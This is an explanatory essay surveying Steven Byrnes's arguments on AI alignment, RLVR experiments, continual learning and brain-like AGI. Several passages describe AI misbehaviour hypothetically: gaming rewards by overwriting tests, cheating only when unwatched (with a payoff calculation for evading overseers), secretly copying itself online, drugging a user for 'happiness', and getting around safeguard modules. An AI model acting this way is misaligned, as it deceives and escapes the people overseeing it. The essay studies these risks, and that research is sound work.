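Byrnes makes a related point with three imaginary pie charts of a model's behaviour. After pretraining, most of the nice behaviour would stay nice, a little would turn into betrayal if the chance arose, and the rest of the chart is grumpy or incoherent. RLHF removes most of the grumpy and incoherent behaviour. The people judging can't tell the two kinds of nice behaviour apart, so RLHF leaves their ratio unchanged. RLVR rewards success by any means, so Byrnes draws a larger treacherous slice in the third chart. He isn't sure whether better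 training could stop this entirely.

Another use of bits is to estimate how quickly a model can learn from reward. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that reinforcement learning yields around a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining. A model may generate a million tokens on a hard task and receive only a pass or fail at the end, which conveys at most one bit, whereas pretraining corrects it at every token. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that generating those tokens costs much more than reading the same amount of text. A company could therefore use more computing for RLVR than for pretraining and still have a model that is mostly an imitator.

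### What experiments show about RLVR

Researchers have tested this by giving real models many attempts at the same problems before and after RLVR. If the earlier version, called the base model, eventually solves everything the later one can, then RLVR has only made good answers more frequent.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RLVR version. Lucky guesses explain little of this advantage. On another benchmark, the team read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had answered correctly and found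 valid reasoning for 24.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports similar results from six comparisons. The trained models could still solve 93% to 99% of the problems that the base models could solve, and they gained fewer new ones than they lost. On puzzles about counting legs, the trained model solved 28% in one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model. With 1,024 attempts, the base model reached 40% and the trained model 30%. On some other tasks, the trained model kept its lead however many attempts both models got.

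The usual training method makes this pattern likely. It scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ spread of rewards

If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward and advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by first showing the model worked solutions to a few problems at the edge of its ability. Compared with the base model, ordinary RLVR lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of half a percentage point, while their method raised it by 9.8 points. The worked solutions came from a teacher, so some of the new ability still came from imitation.

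Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give better evidence in *RL Grokking Recipe* that reward can teach a model something new. They turned a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots into a programming language that no model had seen. A small language model attempted 100 test puzzles 128 times each without solving any. The team first rewarded it for every test case its programs passed, then only for complete solutions. For about 450 further training steps, fewer than 1% of its programs worked. Then its success rate rose sharply, and it eventually solved all the test puzzles.

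*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) proposes that such gains arise because RLVR makes the model reliable at simple steps, which it can then combine into long solutions that the base model never produced. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features inside the network that were not associated with reasoning early in training but were by the end.

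The changes can also be very small. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model whose score on 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. They let the base model write the solutions but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain alone.

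Zhang and colleagues also tested power sampling, a way of getting a base model to favour the answers it was already most likely to give. An earlier study by Karan and Du, which Byrnes cites, had found that power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on a standard mathematics benchmark. On the competition problems, however, it gave no consistent improvement. That removes some of Byrnes's evidence, but the main result fits his view, since the base model wrote 96% of each successful solution. The main result also shows how much a few choices can matter, because solutions nearly doubled in length with the inserted tokens.

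Byrnes has named three results that would confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a language model entirely by RLVR and got one that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if RLVR went so far that the model's written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language, and the model still wasn't ruthless. He would "maybe" be confused if RLVR produced answers that the base model had almost no chance (such as 10⁻¹⁰⁰) of giving under any sampling method. Sun's experiment doesn't establish a probability anywhere near that low, because its 12,800 failures are compatible with an average success rate as high as one in 4,000. None of these experiments used the largest commercial models, which get far more reinforcement learning.

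### Loopholes in the reward

Brain-like AGI would have no human text to imitate, so its wants would have to come from its reward function. Byrnes expects programmers to write this function in ordinary code, which would shape what the AI wants, whatever the programmers intended. Earning high reward in a way the designers didn't intend is called specification gaming, and there are many real examples. A program playing Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an AI went in circles, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. A system that earns reward when its code passes a set of tests can replace the tests with a line that always reports success.

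Byrnes says that people who worked on reinforcement learning or planning algorithms before language models dominated the field will confirm that such methods are ruthless whenever they work at all. Those earlier programs were too weak to do much damage. In his example, a programmer tells a powerful AI that a human's happiness is good. The AI then maximises the probability that the human is happy, which it could do very well by forcibly drugging him. Byrnes has no objection to ruthless search in a chess program or a chip-design tool, where people care only about the result.

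An AI can also pursue the wrong goals when its reward function scores everything correctly, because it evaluates its plans with the learned critic. Suppose the cleaning robot from the earlier example has always found its charging dock in a kitchen. Its critic might learn to assign high value to kitchens, and in a new house the robot would go to the kitchen even if the dock were in another room. This is goal misgeneralization, in which learned goals match the reward in familiar situations but not in new ones.

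The robot would soon correct its mistake, since the missing reward would lower the kitchen's value. Byrnes therefore thinks researchers used to language models, which are trained before they are deployed, worry about goal misgeneralization in many cases where they needn't. He makes two exceptions. Some actions can't be undone, such as building another AGI. An AI with a mistaken goal could also avoid the experience that would correct it, as people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to start wanting it.

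### Learning not to get caught

Byrnes (2025) argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that the natural response to an AI's misbehaviour, adding a penalty, teaches the AI the wrong lesson. He calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on the AI's visible actions and their results. This includes points in a video game, the human judgments used in RLHF and almost every other reward function in the research literature. Such a function can't penalise a theft that nobody detects, so Byrnes expects an AI penalised for stealing to learn to avoid getting caught rather than to stop stealing.

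Suppose honest work earns 1 point, undetected cheating earns 2 and detected cheating loses 10, and the overseers watch 95% of the time. An AI that always cheats averages −9.4 points, and one that never cheats averages 1. An AI that cheats only when nobody is watching does better than both, averaging 1.05.

To get that score, the AI has to know when it is being watched. A successful cheat gains it 1 point over honest work and a failed one loses it 11, so cheating raises its average score only if more than 11 out of 12 attempts succeed. The overseers can raise this threshold with harsher penalties, and they can disguise their checks so that the AI is worse at telling when it is being watched. A commenter on the 2026 post similarly objected that an AI might get more reward by following the rules if chances to cheat were rare and the punishment severe. Byrnes replied that a superintelligence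 could surely work out what people would be looking for and provide it whenever they might be looking.

Byrnes doesn't think traps would change what the AI wants. A prisoner who is caught and punished after several escape attempts still wants to leave, and would do so if the guards were dead and the gate open. Someone who buys a bad scone learns that this scone was bad, but still likes good scones. An AI caught in a trap would likewise conclude that this had been a poor opportunity and get better at recognising good ones. Byrnes still recommends using traps to check whether the AI has gone wrong.

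Some people hope that training will favour "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will know". Byrnes answers that game-playing programs easily learn such exceptions. MuZero, for example, can learn that touching Pac-Man's ghosts is bad except when they turn blue. He takes more seriously a proposal to use AI assistants to improve the monitoring as the AI improves. He grants that this might stop small deceptions from growing into large ones, but argues that the assistants would still miss something and the AI would still be motivated to avoid getting caught.

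Byrnes connects wanting to get away with things to the much more extreme desire to take over the world by pointing out that almost any goal would be easier to reach with outside help. For example, an AI that wants to write a great scientific paper could secretly copy itself onto the internet, where the copy could acquire money, buy computing time and hire ghostwriters. He admits that this argument isn't airtight, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the most rewarding strategy. The argument shows that a behaviorist reward leaves room for such a plan and gives some reason to think that strong training would find it, though how likely that is remains a matter of judgment.

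RLHF is an apparent counterexample, since it uses a behaviorist reward and has produced mostly polite chatbots. Byrnes says RLHF works because it changes the model so little. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained predictions keeps the model choosing among kinds of behaviour that people already show. Without that penalty, hard training on the same reward leads the model to produce high-scoring nonsense, such as "bean" repeated over and over. A brain-like AGI that changed so little would never learn to do anything, so it would need strong training. Byrnes expects that if it also had a brain's ability to make new plans work the first time, it would exploit a flawed reward competently.

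This explains why the good record of RLHF may not carry over to brain-like AGI. It doesn't show that such a system would be treacherous, since nobody has built one. RLVR is a closer test, because it rewards results. Byrnes says it isn't outlandish to think that RLVR on a much larger scale could produce a language model that wants to escape.

Byrnes's preferred solution is a reward function that also depends on what the AI is thinking, as he believes human social drives depend on what a person is thinking. Another proposal, MONA, rewards an AI one short step at a time for actions its overseers approve of, so that it gains nothing from a long plot. Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would make the AI less capable.

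### Two routes to superintelligence

Byrnes thinks language models will never go far beyond what people have written if they continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation. In that case, he expects someone will eventually build superintelligence another way, and it will have to be consequentialist. If developers instead get language models to superintelligence, they will do it by making the models consequentialist, and the influence of human text will have faded. He expects the first outcome but thinks the second would be just as dangerous.

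In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that no person had proved, so the claim about language models needs careful wording. Byrnes's standard is inventing one field after another for centuries without human help, as humanity has done, so a single discovery would not meet it.

Several commenters doubted that imitation and consequentialism are the only possibilities. Byrnes concedes that conventional programming also produces impressive results, but not superintelligence. He says that if there were another promising approach, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This argument is odd because he expects superintelligence to come from an algorithm nobody has discovered, although he does have a particular family of algorithms in mind.

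One commenter suggested letting an AI with human-like intelligence think for a long time, then training it on the best of what it wrote. Byrnes replied that the AI would also train on its own mistakes, which would compound with each round until it produced nonsense. Preventing this requires some way to select which ideas to keep, and he believes that over a long enough period only testing them by their results will work. But testing by results need not make an AI ruthless, since scientists keep the theories that work and mostly stay decent people.

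Other commenters hoped that a language model could become a capable planner while keeping the character it learned from people. One thought there was a better than even chance of getting "nice AIs" this way if developers kept training the model's character alongside its skills, though he was more nervous about superintelligence. Byrnes says that reward would gradually dilute the influence of pretraining, but he can't say how much reinforcement learning this would take. The either-or argument is weakest here because it assumes that the consequentialism needed for superintelligence is enough to override human-like motives, yet people combine consequentialism with those motives every day.

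The commenter who defended strict punishment also argued that natural selection made most people sincere, because our ancestors gained from seeming to be good allies and were good at spotting fakes. He said people could put AIs under the same pressure, and could also see everything an AI does and perhaps read its thoughts. He added that if he only pretended to care about his friends, the effort of keeping up two stories would give him away. Byrnes thinks keeping up two stories is easy, since people discuss a television character and the actor who plays them in the same conversation. He thinks lying to friends is draining because most people feel bad about it.

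Byrnes also thinks the comparison is wrong about what gets selected. Evolution selected the brain's reward function, which over each person's life produces someone who cares about their friends. AI programmers usually write the reward function themselves, and training then selects behaviour that scores well on it. Unless they write one that makes caring rewarding in itself, training won't favour an AI that cares over one that pretends to.

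He agrees that people are capable and mostly kind, and takes this as a sign that a safe design probably exists. He says "probably" because kindness might also depend on growing up in a human body, among other people and at human speed, and programmers couldn't realistically give a machine those conditions.

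## Learning that never stops: the linear algebra test and the sealed box

Byrnes expects language models to stall because he thinks they can't keep building new knowledge on what they have already worked out. He argued this in March 2026 in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* and in the discussion under it, mostly through two thought experiments.

In the linear algebra test, a company trains a language model from scratch on text without linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices, which are grids of numbers) or anything that grew out of it. The company then puts linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window, the text the model can draw on while it writes. Byrnes asks whether the model could answer tricky questions that the books don't cover and take the subject further. He strongly predicts that it couldn't. He doesn't think it would help to add the working notes of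 Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped invent the subject in the 1800s.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". For his sealed box test, Byrnes imagines closing off that datacenter for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world inside for the AIs to live in. If the AIs really were geniuses, whoever opened it would find new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Humanity passed a test like this when it invented language, mathematics and a world economy without anyone supplying the answers. Byrnes thinks language models with fixed weights would fail the test, however long their context windows, though Amodei has suggested that longer windows might be enough.

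A century of discovery means mastering a new field, using it to create the next, and repeating this many times. The linear algebra test covers only one of these steps, and an easier version of it, because a textbook already exists.

### Why a notebook might not be enough

Byrnes distinguishes having information from understanding it. He imagines giving Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC, a database drawn from 1,000 textbooks and ordering him to invent a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. When Grog looks up the safe energy for a pulsed laser, he has to ask what a laser is. A modern engineer keeps the same safety manual within reach, but she can use it because she has spent years learning optics. Byrnes says a language model seldom looks like Grog because pretraining has already given it some understanding of nearly everything people have written down.

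His argument about the test depends on how the network computes. A language model is a stack of layers, and one run up the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token. Each layer works on the results of the layers below it, including their results for earlier tokens. Layer 8 at the 72nd token can therefore use what layer 7 computed at the 12th token, but layer 4 at the 72nd token can't. Within one pass, a chain of reasoning can't have more steps than the stack has layers, no matter how much text is in the context window.

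Concepts in linear algebra build on one another in long chains. For example, an eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, so understanding eigenvectors requires knowing how a matrix acts on a direction. A model that was trained on linear algebra in pretraining has these concepts in its weights and can use them from the lowest layers up. The model in the test would have to work them out from one layer to the next, and Byrnes thinks it would run out of layers.

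The model could write notes, but its weights would stay the same, so it would reread them knowing no more than when it started the textbook. A student's notes help her because her brain has changed by the time she rereads them. Byrnes adds that if she could send them back to her younger self, they wouldn't save her much time, since a textbook is already more or less a set of notes from someone who understands the subject.

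Byrnes applies the same reasoning to imitation. Suppose a transformer watches another program learn the video game Breakout over a million updates to that program's weights. To keep improving after the recording ends, the transformer would have to work out, with its own weights frozen, what millions more updates would do to the other network. An imitator with unlimited computing power could find the learning program itself and run it, but a real one can only find the closest approximation that fits in a forward pass. Byrnes accepts evidence that a forward pass can mimic a few steps of weight updating, which might cover what a person learns in a minute. He thinks a model can imitate a person as they are today, or after a month of studying category theory, but can't imitate how they changed in a way that would carry over to a field nobody has written about.

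### Whether written reasoning removes the limit

The best reply came from a commenter who pointed out that every token a model writes is fed back into its first layer. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore carry out a chain of up to a million steps. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token carries at most 16 bits from one pass to the next, but the commenter thought that could be enough. The model could write a good explanation of what a matrix does, and its early layers could then form a rich summary of the explanation for later passes to use. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations that suit its early layers, and to try another when one isn't helping.

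Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations of matrices. Anything the model writes only adds to the text that each new pass has to process with the same number of layers. He claims that no text could explain eigenvectors, within a single pass, to a network that had not been trained on linear algebra.

The commenter agreed that this would settle the matter if it were true, but thought a suitable text might well exist for some near-future model, even if finding it was messy and extremely inefficient, as the human invention of linear algebra was. The commenter also doubted that AI needs learning this thorough to automate AI research, because the field's main concepts are already well developed and models know them. The exchange ended there. Byrnes's claim covers every possible text, and he supports it with an intuition about how many steps understanding takes, which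 nobody has measured.

Others suggested changing the network. If the first layer could read the last layer's results from the previous token, much more than 16 bits would pass from one token to the next. A network could also carry forward a billion numbers as it reads and update them the way a learning program updates weights. Byrnes grants that this second design could work in principle, but he doubts that training would ever find the right way to update the numbers, and he expects the design to run many orders of magnitude slower than doing the learning directly.

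One commenter worried that the same argument, made ten years earlier, would have ruled out programming tasks that models now complete, which take people eight hours and involve getting to know unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take a century of reading day and night, could do those tasks just by recombining what they knew, without learning anything new. That may be right, but his view is then hard to test with ordinary tasks, because he can attribute almost any success to recombination.

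Some researchers have tried to train imitators that learn with fixed weights, by showing a transformer long records of other programs improving at games. Byrnes thinks their results are misleading. Someone who watches a friend take an hour and 20 attempts to beat a video game opponent, and then wins on their own second try, has learned how to beat that opponent but not how to learn. He wants to see the imitator discover strategies better than any in the records. A commenter who had offered a counterexample conceded that its graph didn't show this, though he thought other results might. Another commenter trained a small network to copy a strategy for choosing between slot machines. The training records stopped after 50 rounds, but the network kept learning until the 100th. This is learning with fixed weights, but it involves no new concepts, because the strategy only needs running totals for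 each machine.

### Models that have never met the subject

When Byrnes described the linear algebra test, he said nobody had run it. Running it requires training a new model on old text. Telling a modern model to pretend it is 1930 isn't enough because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the closest attempt so far. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They tested a series of such models on Python, a programming language from 1991. They gave each model a few example functions in its context window and 100 attempts at each problem in a standard programming test. Every correct answer was either a simple one-line program or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case,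 the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly with model size, and models of the same design trained on the web did far better.

Byrnes would predict this, but the evidence is weak. Talkie is far smaller than the leading models of 2026, had no training in long reasoning, and received a handful of examples instead of a textbook. The filter also missed some later text, since the model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

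Researchers could also use old text to test invention, as in the sealed box. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The researcher Michael Hla trained a model on pre-1900 text to see whether it could work out quantum mechanics. According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, Hla's model has 3.3 billion weights, a quarter as many as talkie, so a failure would be weak evidence about larger models.

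In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained small networks on sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, in which zero never appeared as a number, only as the last digit of numbers like 10. None of the networks could handle sums involving zero, whether or not they had first learned English. When the team included 64 such sums among the 10,000 training examples, a network that knew English got more than 60% of the test sums right. A network without English needed about twice as many examples. So the networks didn't work out the idea of zero on their own, but training easily put it into their weights once the examples included it. These networks were the size of GPT-2 and answered without writing out any reasoning.

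Much stronger models also fall back on what they already know. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to infer and apply unfamiliar laws of physics. Of the 15 trials in each world, they passed 6 where force equals mass times velocity, 6 under Aristotle's mechanics, and none in an invented "Decay World". There, they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often used real physics to calculate its size.

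The best evidence against Byrnes comes from *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), which describes a transformer trained only on artificial sequences, with no human language. When given real text in its context window, the network initially did no better than random guessing, with 8 bits of error per byte. After a million bytes, its error had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. It also learned from numerals in the window to count, compare quantities and add approximately. Evidently, a network can learn a good deal from its context that isn't in its weights, if its training prepares it to. But approximate addition is still much simpler than linear algebra, and predicting a text is easier than extending the ideas in it.

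Reinforcement learning can also improve how a model studies, as the commenter had hoped. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a 35-billion-weight model access to mathematics textbooks. It could view the table of contents, search for words and read sections while it worked on a proof. Training rewarded correct proofs, with a bonus if the model had consulted the book. Its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 79.5%, and it also improved in probability and statistics, which this training had left out.

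Much of that gain came from better proof-writing in general, since the trained model still scored 71.7% without a book. Access to a book lowered the score by 4 points before training and raised it by 8 afterwards, so the model had learned to study. But even before this training, the model could prove 55.7% of the theorems without a book, so it already knew much of the mathematics. The linear algebra test would remove that knowledge.

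*CL-bench* (2026) comes closer to removing it by using tasks that depend on new or very obscure material. Without that material, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of 1,000 sampled tasks, so models that succeed have to learn from what they read. The material averages about 10,000 tokens, much shorter than a textbook. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve techniques for helping models use the material did little better than supplying the full text.

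### Methods that change the weights

Other researchers try to get new material into the weights while a model is in use. The slow way is to have one copy of the model answer questions with a document in its context window, then train a second copy to give the same answers without the document. This can take more than 100 seconds for a short passage. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate network that reads the document and produces a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, in under a second. The language model's own weights stay frozen, and the adapter supplies the information from the document.

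The team, mostly from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, tested this on a model with about two billion weights. On a standard reading comprehension test, the model with the adapter scored 82.5% as high as it did with the passage in view. In another test, the team hid a four-digit number in a text. The network that makes the adapters had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, but the method recovered the number with near-perfect accuracy from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times the length of the model's context window.

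A commenter offered Doc-to-LoRA as evidence that continual learning was close. Byrnes called such ideas "cool" but said they weren't what he meant. The training method supports him, because the adapter is trained to reproduce the frozen model's output with the document in its context. If the model can't understand a linear algebra textbook in its context, the adapter will reproduce that failure.

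Later work in 2026 scaled up the method and somewhat improved its results. *Internalizer* (2026) applies it to a model with 284 billion weights. With nothing in its context window, the adapted model correctly predicted 84.9% of the tokens in unseen documents, about 22 points more than without the adapter, though the documents were no longer than 4,096 tokens. The method in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) answers questions better than earlier adapter generators but still does worse than having the full text in view. *Latent Merger* (2026) deals with combining adapters from several documents into one. Any system that accumulates knowledge would need something like this, but it would also have to use earlier documents to understand later ones.

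Test-time training goes further, because the model keeps adjusting some of its own weights as it reads. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes how Google's Titans does this by storing in its memory module whatever it predicted badly. The same team's next design, Hope, has blocks of weights that update at different speeds. The fast ones pick up new material and the slow ones retain it. In one experiment, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little written material. A model that relied on its context window alone lost most of its Manchu after learning Kalamang. A model with three update speeds did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language. Of all these methods, Hope comes closest to Byrnes's definition, but its largest version trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, and retaining two languages is much easier than founding a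 science. It would also be expensive to offer as a product, since each customer would need separate weights instead of sharing one copy.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that developers can do without any of this. After each task, the model would write a few short notes that stay in its context window permanently, and longer documentation that it can look up. To train this skill, a developer would give the notes to a fresh copy of the model, score that copy on similar and different tasks, and deduct points for length. The essay assumes a window of a million tokens, with half reserved for the current task. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of notes, would fill the other half in 50 days, and by then a new model could be available to condense the notes. This may well be enough for most office work. But in the sealed box, the new models would have to learn from what the old ones had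 written.

Byrnes agrees that such a loop would be real continual learning, because a program would keep updating the weights, but he doesn't think it would produce useful new concepts. A commenter cited a recent success in mathematics as a sign that it might. Byrnes declined to argue the point ("Time will tell!"), but noted that the system had used the proof-checking program Lean to find out which of its ideas were right, while people did mathematics for centuries without such a program. AI systems proved much harder theorems later in 2026, but proving theorems falls short of his standard of inventing one field after another.

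Measuring progress is also difficult, because a high score may only reflect what a model knew at the start. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) presents a benchmark that separates a model's initial ability from what it gains through experience, and tests whether those gains last when the environment changes.

### What continual learning would do to safety

An AI that could pass the sealed-box test would be much harder to keep safe than a chatbot. Byrnes divides open-ended learning into generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that later ideas build on earlier ones. Today people do much of the selecting by writing the training text, judging answers and choosing problems. Inside the box, the AI would have to select ideas itself, and Byrnes expects it to keep whatever serves its goals. After a century, its ideas would depend little on anything people had written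 or approved.

Its behaviour could change even if its goals stayed the same, because it would discover new options. For instance, the AI that drugs its user to make him happy might only have told him jokes until it learned enough pharmacology. New ideas can also change a goal directly, as when people who have devoted their lives to a religion stop believing in it.

Yudkowsky and Soares often compare this to evolution. In Byrnes's summary, their point is that evolution made humans who don't care about inclusive genetic fitness, meaning how well their genes spread. Wanting sex reliably led to children until people invented contraception. In 2022 Soares coined "sharp left turn" for the moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour doesn't. Some researchers expect good behaviour to extend more easily than ability, since it is usually easier to recognise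 a good outcome than to bring one about. That is reasonable for outcomes people can understand, but less reassuring for inventions that depend on a century of science nobody outside the box has seen.

Safety tests would also go out of date, as Choi warned at Davos. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* adds that some alignment research assumes frozen weights. For example, a researcher who had identified which parts of a network signal deception would have to keep checking that they still did. If each customer's copy learned separately, a company with a million customers would have a million different models to test.

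In many safety plans, a weaker AI that developers trust supervises a stronger one that they don't. This is easier when both have learned from much the same text, because the supervisor then knows the concepts the stronger AI is using. A supervisor looking into the sealed box would be like the model with the linear algebra textbooks, and if Byrnes is right about fixed weights, no explanation from the learner would help. The developers could let the supervisor learn the new science too, but then it would also have changed since they decided to trust it. They could instead make the learner stop after each discovery until people caught up, but it would then lose most of the speed that made it valuable.

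How much of this would apply to a continually learning language model depends on how it learns. Notes in plain English would be the safest method, because people can read and delete them and the weights stay as they were when the developers tested them. But *Prosaic Continual Learning* warns that training might push the notes towards a dense, hard-to-read style. Adapters like Sakana's mostly add information and leave the underlying model with the character it got from people, but they could also alter its behaviour. Charakorn and colleagues suggest using them to store safety instructions, and a hostile document might insert its own instructions the same way.

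A language model that updated its weights for months based on reward would be much closer to the brain-like AGI Byrnes fears. Unlike that AGI, it would start with motives learned from human writing, but each update could weaken them a little. Even if those motives lasted, the problems with testing and supervision would arise because the AI would learn things its overseers hadn't.

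## Building a cortex with or without human drives

Byrnes thinks a machine that learns as brains do could still become ruthless. Most people keep learning all their lives without becoming ruthless, but he thinks their decency depends on a small part of the brain that does little of the thinking, and that engineers could build a brilliant machine without copying that part.

He divides the brain into two subsystems. The larger, which he calls the learning subsystem, includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala and parts of the basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum. He thinks it starts out useless to a newborn, like a network with random weights, and then learns almost everything the person will ever know. The smaller, the steering subsystem, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution built its circuits, which supply reflexes and the reward function.

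A hungry person might remember food by a river and more food across a field where tigers live. The cortex supplies both plans, and the steering subsystem responds to the thought of tigers with a burst of stress hormone, so the person drops the plan to cross the field. The steering subsystem is too simple to contain the concept of a tiger. Byrnes thinks the brain solves this problem with a learned critic, which stores values for patterns of activity in the cortex. In a robot building a colony on Mars, value would pass from the colony to the oxygen machine it needs, then to a gear in that machine and the lubricant for the gear.

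The evidence is strongest for the innate part. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that drive aggression, care for the young, or a longing for company after isolation. There is also good evidence that the cortex is flexible, since areas that normally handle vision take on touch or hearing in blind people. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain, thinks it does. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think evolution built specialised modules into it. If they are right, engineers would have to copy more than a learning algorithm, and some of what makes people sociable might be built into the cortex.

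Neuroscientists also reject the popular story of a new brain wrapped around an old "lizard" one. Birds and reptiles have a structure closely related to the mammalian cortex, and the human cerebellum and thalamus expanded along with the cortex. Byrnes divides the brain by which parts learn from scratch, regardless of when they evolved, so this objection doesn't apply to his division.

### Hawkins's map that wants nothing

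Jeff Hawkins accepts much the same division but finds it reassuring. He founded Numenta, a company that studies the neocortex, the main part of the cortex in mammals. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he compares the neocortex to a map, which raiders can use to find a town but which has no goals of its own. He places lust and the urge to dominate in the older brain, so engineers who copied only the neocortex would leave them out. They would then add goals and safeguards, as carmakers add automatic brakes. He argues that a disaster would require a machine to obey its first order, ignore every later one, and control enough of the world's resources that nobody could stop it.

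In a 2025 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 281*), he repeated that a neocortex has no desires of its own and that the risk comes from how people use it.

Byrnes credits Hawkins with first interesting him in the idea that neuroscience could lead to AGI. In his 2021 review of Hawkins's book, he agreed that goals are separate from intelligence, but argued that people will want machines that do things. Hawkins himself imagines robots building a habitat on Mars, and someone would have to give them goals for that work. Even a goal that looks harmless can have bad results. An AI that wanted only to satisfy its curiosity might seek control over its situation in case people stopped bringing it interesting problems.

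Safeguards have a similar problem. If a module that stops an AI from copying itself understands the world, the module needs good motives too. Otherwise it is simple code that a much cleverer AI may want to get around. Byrnes would still install one, mainly for use while the AI isn't yet very capable.

Byrnes's other reply is that a learner without reward wouldn't become very competent. He once liked the idea of an AI that only predicts, but gave it up after a month or two. Such a system improves by discarding predictions that turn out wrong. But predictions like "I will move my arm" and "I will now break this problem into parts" come true whenever the system acts on them, so prediction error can't show which of these actions are worth taking, whereas reward can. Byrnes expected a pure predictor to handle questions whose answers come to mind at once, but not to learn when to brainstorm or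 abandon a dead end. He acknowledged that someone might find a way around this.

Evidence from language models partly supports Byrnes. Pretrained models can pick up step-by-step reasoning from human text, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes that reasoning far more reliable. Still, this shows only that a capable machine needs some reward, which could be points for correct proofs. Hawkins may well be right that engineers can leave out the urge to dominate. Byrnes agrees that they could, but doubts that whatever they put in its place would be harmless.

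In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins describes how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and he recommends doing so. He hopes that human knowledge will outlast human biology, and would like people to put that knowledge ahead of their animal drives. Byrnes thinks the love of knowledge, like those drives, comes from the hypothalamus and brainstem. He found it odd that Hawkins could plan to defy his own built-in motives and see no danger in machines that might do the same.

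### Dileep George's tools

Dileep George co-founded Numenta with Hawkins in 2005, started the AI company Vicarious in 2010 and moved to DeepMind in 2022. He compares language models to airships and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers, whose machine performed much worse than airships at first. In *Dileep George*, a May 2024 interview from The Trajectory, he argued that people should keep strong AI as a tool rather than let it become their successor. He expected people to notice problems as AI developed and to adapt.

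Byrnes replied that year. He agreed with George about the limits of language models and the importance of the cortex, and was also unenthusiastic about regulating giant training runs. To test the idea of AI as a tool, he asked whether AIs would eventually found and run almost all companies. He saw no reason they wouldn't, once anyone could copy software that did the job as well as Jeff Bezos. Even without robots, an AI could pay someone to carry a camera and repeat what it said through an earpiece.

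Byrnes also doubted that people would fix problems once they saw them. An AI that cares nothing for people can still make money for its owner, much as slaveholders profited from enslaved people who hated them and were waiting to revolt. He therefore asked George to reorder his research and work out how to give such an AI good motives before finding out how the cortex learns. Byrnes thinks that understanding how the cortex learns contributes almost nothing to designing good motives, because motives come from a different part of the brain. He couldn't recall George ever discussing an AGI's motives, so he responded to a range of positions George might hold.

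### Why most people are kind

Byrnes thinks human kindness comes from innate social drives, which most people have and sociopaths largely lack, rather than from intelligence or upbringing. High-functioning sociopaths can run organisations and read other people well without caring about them. In *Foom & Doom 2* he adds that psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others instead taught them to fake empathy better.

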